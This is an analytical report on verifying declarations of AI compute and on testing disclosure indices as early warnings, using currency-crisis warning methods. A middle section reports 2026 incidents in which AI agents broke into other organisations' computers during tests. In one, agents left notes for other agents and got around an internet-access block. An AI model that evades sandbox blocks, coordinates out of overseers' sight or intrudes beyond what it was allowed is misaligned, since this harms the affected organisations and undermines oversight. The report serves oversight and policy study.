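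To check completeness, analysts have to look for sites that the developer did not mention. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 110 megawatts at OpenAI's average power use per H100-equivalent, just above the size at which Epoch AI says its coverage becomes patchy. Split across five sites, it would draw 22 megawatts at each. Some of Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Wasil and colleagues point out that an owner could also try to hide a site by building it underground or beside a power plant, or by pumping its heat into a lake.

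Splitting a cluster across sites makes training less efficient, which gives developers some reason to keep their chips together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this loss of efficiency to shrink as developers get better at training across several data centres. A state trying to break an agreement would have the strongest reason to accept the loss. Outside evidence is therefore most reliable for big, conspicuous sites whose owners aren't trying to conceal them.

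### What independent verification would add

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations confidentially declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for, and that a verifier check that the declarations are correct and complete. The proposal concerns treaties, and an index doesn't need the part that tests whether models obey agreed rules. The remaining checks would answer most of the questions that satellite images leave open.

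Declared ownership is the simplest claim to check. Inspectors could visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Servers around the world might one day locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies, since the delay shows roughly how far away it is. At present, someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position.

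Checking **declared use** means establishing that the chips did the work their owner claims. A verifier could rerun random segments of a training run and check whether the results roughly match. The rerun has to happen on a cluster that both sides trust not to leak the model. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the unsolved problems, along with stopping developers from faking a record that passes the test.

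**Undeclared use** can happen in a known data centre or a hidden one. In a known data centre, the verifier can add up the hours the chips were available and compare them with the declared work. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If power sensors let the verifier account for these to within 5%, nearly 11 million could go unexplained. At 40% of peak speed, that is enough for a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, over the EU's threshold but far below California's. Devices that record data passing between chips could add detail, but the most thorough versions would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

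To find hidden data centres, both groups trust tracing chips more than searching for buildings. One company makes nearly all of the leading chips, so a verifier could start at its factory and trace random samples to their owners throughout the chips' lives. This would have caught many smuggled chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them.

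| Task | Possible soon, with access | Needs development or setting up |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm declared chips | Counting by inspectors, with cameras | Chips that report their own location |
| Confirm declared use | Interviews with staff, and whistleblowing programmes | Repeating samples of the work on a trusted cluster |
| Find undeclared use in known data centres | Interviews and whistleblowing programmes | Power sensors, network monitors and secure logs on the chips |
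| Find undeclared chips | National intelligence and whistleblowing programmes | Tracing samples of chips from factory to disposal |

The methods that depend on people need little new technology, and a large project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. But nobody knows how well these methods would work against a state that used a small, loyal and closely watched team. Such teams could become even smaller as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

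The technical methods are further from use. Scher and Thiergart concluded that the vast majority of the mechanisms they studied needed years of research, although one kind of secure add-on processor might take less than two years. Security built into today's chips is a doubtful basis for verification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant technologies from Intel and AMD. Baker and colleagues estimated that replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion.

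A verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If it had a 90% chance of catching a false statement about compute use but a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, a cheat would build the hidden cluster. More careful checks of declared sites would therefore do little for early warning unless the search for undeclared chips also improved.

### Why states and companies object

Companies worry most about their models and code. To repeat part of a training run, a verifier needs the data, the program and saved copies of the model, which together are the developer's most valuable secrets. Governments share that concern, and also worry that a rival's monitoring device could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, and that a list of data centres could be used to choose targets in a war. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate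 power in whoever runs it.

Remedies have been proposed for most of these objections. Both sides could inspect the design of every device, and a trusted cluster could release only a "pass" or "fail". But these remedies depend on the technology that needs the most development. Physical inspection is ready now, but it requires the access that states and companies are most reluctant to give. An international agency might seem less threatening than a rival government, but it would lack the intelligence services of a large state. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

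Counting chips is much less sensitive than checking how they are used, because inspectors don't have to see any code. The total stock is also the most useful figure for detecting a hidden build-up. If an index's publishers want to move beyond outside evidence, they should therefore start by asking developers to allow a count. Evaluators working inside companies could do it if their agreements covered hardware as well as models.

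### What an index may claim

Readers will assume a published number has some authority behind it, so an index should state how far anyone has checked each item. For example, a developer might declare 800,000 H100-equivalents at five sites and state that it has no others.

| Level of checking | What the index may claim about the five sites | What it may claim about other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | The developer declares 800,000 | The developer states that it has none |
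| Cross-checked from outside | Permits, images and spending are consistent with 800,000, within a stated range | Analysts found no other large site in the areas and records they searched |
| Inspected | Inspectors counted a stated number on a stated date | Inspectors traced a sample of chips from the factory and found none unaccounted for |

The claims in the last column are always weaker, so an index should not label the whole declaration "verified" based on visits to the five sites. It should label correctness and completeness separately. A declaration might be inspected for one and unchecked for the other, which will probably be the best available result for some years.

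The index should publish the label beside the score but not count it toward the score. Satellite images are better for some countries than others, and a developer shouldn't lose points because clouds or unpublished permits prevented a check. When outside evidence contradicts a declaration, the index should publish both figures and ask the developer to explain. One in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4, so a single mismatch may well be the analyst's mistake. Analyst error is a much less likely explanation when two unrelated sources, such as a permit and a supplier's sales, both contradict the declaration.

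## Turning scores into a warning and testing it

When a permit and a supplier's sales both contradict a declaration, someone has to decide whether the contradiction is large enough to act on. If they decide case by case, nobody can tell afterwards how well the method worked. A warning system needs a rule, fixed in advance, that specifies the event it warns of, the threshold at which a signal becomes an alarm, and the period after an alarm within which the event must occur.

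Economists have built and tested such rules for currency crises since the 1990s. The rules' record gives a fair idea of what an index of compute disclosure could achieve, though the economists had far more data.

### The signals approach

In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed watching several economic indicators that tend to behave unusually before a currency collapses. When an indicator crosses its threshold, it signals that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

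Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, describe how this works. The economists count a month as a crisis if a weighted average of the fall in a currency's value and the fall in the country's foreign reserves is more than three standard deviations above its mean, which is very unusual. The threshold for each indicator is a percentile of the country's own history. If the threshold for domestic credit growth is 80, for example, the indicator signals in the 20% of months when that country's credit growth is highest.

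Each month then falls into one of four groups:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often an indicator signals at the wrong time and at the right time:

noise-to-signal ratio = (false alarms ÷ all months with no crisis ahead) ÷ (hits ÷ all months with a crisis ahead)

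An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless, because it signals as often in quiet times as before a crisis. Berg and Pattillo tested 15 indicators on 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995, a period with up to 70 crises. Only eight had a ratio below 1. The best was the gap between a country's real exchange rate and its trend, at 0.25, and the worst was growth in bank deposits, at 1.63.

Kaminsky later combined the indicators into a single measure, weighting each one by 1 divided by its ratio. The exchange rate gets a weight of 4, while an indicator with a ratio of 0.8 gets 1.25. This would weight an early-warning index better than giving every item one point, because the weights depend on how well each item has warned in the past. But it can't be done for compute until there is a record of events.

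### How the alarm did on later crises

A rule usually fits the data used to choose it. Berg and Pattillo therefore asked how useful the method would have been just before the Asian crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds with data up to April 1995 and applied them to later months.

| Alarm sounds when the estimated probability of a crisis exceeds | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that were false |
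|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 117 | 1 | 17% |
| 25% | 31 | 91 | 52 | 63% |
| 25%, with two indicators added | 39 | 83 | 59 | 60% |

At the 50% threshold, nearly all the alarms were correct, but the model missed 96% of the months before a crisis. At 25%, it caught a quarter of those months, but most of its alarms were false. A crisis followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the months without an alarm, so the model was better than guessing. The other two models that Berg and Pattillo tested gave no useful forecasts.

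Later studies came to similar conclusions. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that the signals approach anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* names two that Edison identified, which are that the approach had a high rate of false alarms and could not predict exactly when a crisis would happen. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) looked at models that IMF staff had tracked since 1999. One long-range model did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts, while two short-range private-sector models generally did poorly.

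Banking crises may be easier to predict. According to Beutel (2018), conventional statistical models would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis for many countries, and machine learning does not yet improve on them much.

Berg and Pattillo also warn that a successful system may stop working once it is published, because people react to it. If a government heeds an alarm and avoids a crisis, the records will show a false alarm. The problem would be worse for compute because, while governments generally want to avoid a currency crisis, a developer hiding chips wants to avoid setting off the alarm. If it knows that the alarm sounds when a score falls by ten points, it can let its score fall by nine.

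### What a halt in disclosure would tell us

Suppose the event is the start of a hidden build-up of compute within a year, and the alarm is a halt in disclosure. Suppose also that 5% of the developers and states in the index begin a build-up in a given year, and that 60% of these stop disclosing, compared with 20% of the others. These numbers are purely illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. Out of 1,000 developers and states, the results would be:

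| | Stop disclosing | Keep disclosing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin a hidden build-up | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Do not | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 that stop disclosing, 30 have begun a build-up. A halt therefore raises the probability of a build-up from 5% to about 14%, and 86% of the alarms are false. Continued disclosure lowers the probability to about 2.6%.

The alarm's noise-to-signal ratio is 0.33, lower than that of every currency indicator except the exchange rate. Most of its warnings are false because hidden build-ups are rare in this example. In Berg and Pattillo's test, a crisis was ahead in 27% of the months. If hidden build-ups were that common, the same halt would raise the probability of one to 52%.

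The result is sensitive to all three assumptions:

| Base rate | Stop disclosing, of those that begin a build-up | Stop disclosing, of the others | Probability of a build-up after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| 1% | 60% | 20% | 3% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 39% |
| 5% | 60% | 50% | 6% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% | 3% |

Reducing halts in disclosure among innocent developers improves the warning much more than catching a few more guilty ones. Such halts seem to be common now, since half of the 14 companies that wrote their own reports for the Stanford index in 2024 did not do so in 2025. If half of innocent developers stop disclosing in a year, a halt is almost worthless as a warning.

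In the last row, developers with something to hide are more likely than others to keep disclosing, because they don't want to attract attention. A halt is then slightly reassuring. Such behaviour is quite possible, since the Soviet Union filed declarations on biology while running a secret weapons programme.

### When 14% is worth acting on

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the response. A response is worth making if the probability of a build-up is greater than the cost of the response divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose that detecting a hidden build-up early would save a rival government $10 billion, and that any of these responses would succeed:

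| Cost of the response | Share of the loss | When it is worth making |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | Always, even if disclosure continues |
| $1 billion | 10% | Only after a halt |
| $3 billion | 30% | Never on this evidence |

The alarm changes the decision only for responses that cost between 2.6% and 14% of the loss. A letter asking why a developer stopped disclosing costs almost nothing, so a regulator should send one after every halt. Export controls would be hard to justify because about six times out of seven they would punish someone who had done nothing wrong.

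A 14% alarm is probably most useful for deciding where to look next. The odds of a build-up after a halt are 3 to 19. If analysts then find signs of undeclared chips in satellite images, and such signs are also three times as likely with a build-up as without one, the odds rise to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. This calculation is valid only if the signs are independent of the halt. A fall in the developer's score wouldn't count as further evidence, because the halt would have caused it.

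### Low scores, falling scores and gaps

A halt is one possible signal, but an index could also trigger a warning when a score is low or falling, or when a declaration is well below an outside estimate.

A low score mostly reflects habitual secrecy. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI all scored zero on compute in 2025. A warning triggered by low scores would flag them every year they disclose nothing, so it couldn't show when something had changed.

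A fall in score is less affected by how much a developer habitually discloses, because it compares the developer with its own past, as the signals approach does for countries. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, AI21 Labs' by nine, Google's by six, Anthropic's by five and Amazon's by two. A threshold of 20 points would have given two alarms, 10 points three, and five points six. Changes to the indicators may account for part of each fall.

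A company's score can also fall when the company is of little concern. Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. A compute alarm should detect this, but the training run AI21 Labs had disclosed a year earlier used less than a hundredth of California's compute threshold. The most secretive developers would never set off the alarm, because their scores are already zero and can't fall further.

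The gap between a declaration and an outside estimate is the signal least affected by habitual secrecy. A developer may be secretive about everything else, but there will be no gap if its declared number of chips is right. The main difficulty is the error in the estimate. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's computing power are probably within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an alarm would work roughly as follows for a developer that declares only half of its chips at a site:

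| Alarm sounds when the estimate exceeds the declaration by a factor of | Honest developers flagged | Developers declaring half their chips flagged | Probability of concealment after an alarm, if 5% conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10% | 91% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 50% | 86% |

These results are optimistic, because mistaking one type of chip for another can double an estimate. They also cover only sites that analysts know about. If one in five developers that conceal chips kept them at known sites, the stricter alarm would catch only about one in ten of all concealing developers. It would rarely go off, but more than half of its warnings would still be correct.

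If a developer declares nothing, there is no gap to measure. Analysts can then only watch whether outside estimates of its stock are growing.

### The AI agent intrusions of 2026

There is no record of confirmed hidden build-ups to test these alarms on. In a series of incidents in 2026, AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests, and these incidents might seem like a substitute. Four developers have disclosed or confirmed such cases.

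| Developer | When it happened | Organisations affected | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face and others | 16 July, with OpenAI's role disclosed on 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | Three | 30 July |
| Meta | No date reported | At least one | Early August |
| Google | May | Three | By early October |

The Hugging Face case has the best evidence because the victim and the developer, OpenAI, both published accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself and concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried it out.

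OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the earlier history. The agents responsible ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. On 12 May one of them left a note for other agents on a server that OpenAI used for software packages, and on 26 May an agent got around the block on internet access. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

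OpenAI therefore had signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them. The signs were in its internal records, which no public index covers. Even the quarterly declarations proposed earlier would have been too late, because figures for the end of June would not have been published until the end of July.

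Anthropic began looking for similar cases two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the review, these cases might have gone undetected.

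Meta's case became public when The Information, a technology news site, broke the story, which Meta then confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside company that runs cybersecurity tests, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The evidence on Google is thinner. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Google had confirmed its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular.

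### A test that seems to work

All four developers did badly on compute disclosure in the 2025 Stanford index, with Anthropic and OpenAI earning 0% of the compute points, Google 11% and Meta 22%. They also hold the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026. Each result in the table counts as an alarm, on the assumption that no other company had a case, though nobody knows whether that is true. The last column shows how often an equal number of companies chosen at random would include at least as many of the four.

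| Alarm | Companies scored | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Noise-to-signal ratio | Chance of doing as well at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute score below the average of 26% | 13 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.67 | 29% |
| Compute score of zero | 13 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.44 | 35% |
| Total score down by ten points or more | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Top-four safety grade | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |

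Low compute scores flagged all four companies with cases, but they flagged ten of the 13 companies in total, and a random choice of ten would include all four fairly often. The ratios for the second and third alarms are about as good as those of the better currency indicators, but random choices would do as well more than a third of the time.

The only alarm that clearly beats chance is a high safety grade. Two explanations for this are more plausible than the face-value reading, which is that governments should worry most about the companies with the best safety practices.

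One explanation is that these companies run more tests in which such an incident can happen. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because it runs a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that ran 5,000 similar tests would expect about 0.2 such runs, so it would probably have nothing to report.

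The other is that open companies may report more. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, whereas a company that never looked would have no known cases. The Stanford index has a group of indicators on how companies monitor their models after release, including whether they disclose major security incidents. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on all of these indicators, and the table counts them as having had no intrusion. If some of them did have one, the results could change completely. A company can also be open about incidents and secretive about compute, as Anthropic was.

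### Why four cases prove nothing

Neither index was built to predict intrusions. None of the Stanford compute items would show whether a test environment is properly cut off from the internet, and strengths in other areas can hide a weakness in testing in the Safety Index's average grade. An intrusion by an AI agent is also a different event from a hidden build-up of chips, so a good warning of one might be useless for the other.

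The dates are also a problem. The Safety Index collected evidence until 3 June, after Google's case and the earliest of Anthropic's but before the public knew of either, so a high grade can't count as a forecast for those cases. The Stanford scores came before the cases, but they describe models from the spring of 2025, not the ones that broke into other organisations a year later.

The four cases are also not independent. Three of the developers' cases occurred in tests involving Irregular, so one company's mistakes may explain much of the pattern. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also links OpenAI to Irregular, but OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach happened during internal evaluations, so the link may concern a separate case. The discoveries were also connected, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search.

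With so few cases, anyone who tests enough indicators will find one that seems to work. If someone compared all 100 Stanford indicators with the four cases, as many as five could pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Berg and Pattillo give the same warning about currency crises, even though they had up to 70 crises to study.

### What a fair test would need

The index first needs stable indicators, because an alarm based on a change in score is meaningless if the items change each year. The designers would also have to fix the event to be predicted, the alarm threshold and the time window before seeing the results. If they published the threshold, developers could stay just on the safe side of it. The designers could instead publish a hash of the rule and reveal the rule after the test, so that others could check it had not been altered.

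**Enough cases** will be much harder to get. If ten developers begin hidden build-ups and six of them stop disclosing beforehand, the true share of such developers who stop first could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%. The low end is barely above the 20% assumed earlier for innocent developers. With 12 out of 20, the range narrows to 36% to 81%, which would be fairly good evidence that the alarm works.

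At a base rate of 5%, an index of 13 developers would record a build-up about every 18 months and take about 31 years to collect 20 cases. An index of 100 developers and states would take four years at the same base rate, but the rate would probably be lower because most of those added would be too small to carry out a large build-up.

**Independent confirmation** means that someone other than the developer must establish whether the event happened. The Hugging Face intrusion meets this standard because the victim detected it. Anthropic's cases don't meet it yet, although the company was discussing an outside review with METR. Copying a disclosure into another database doesn't make it independent. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary of much the same events as Anthropic's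 own report.

A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations for evaluations of the most advanced models. If the law required every developer to report intrusions, the difference between open and secretive companies would matter less, though a company could still fail to look for intrusions.

Investigators could also distort the results by looking harder at developers that have set off an alarm. In the earlier example, 30 of the 50 developers and states with a build-up stopped disclosing. Suppose investigators eventually find 20 of those 30 but only 5 of the 20 that kept disclosing. Then 80% of known build-ups would have followed a halt in disclosure, when the true figure is 60%. To avoid this, investigators should check some developers chosen at random, whatever their scores. They should also record every response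 to an alarm, so that an alarm that led someone to prevent a build-up isn't counted as false.

A more practical start would be to test the index on events that happen more often. For example, it could be used to predict which owners left a data centre above 50 megawatts out of their last declaration. Permits and satellite images could confirm many of these cases within a year or two without the owner's help. An index that couldn't predict these omissions would be unlikely to detect a carefully hidden build-up.
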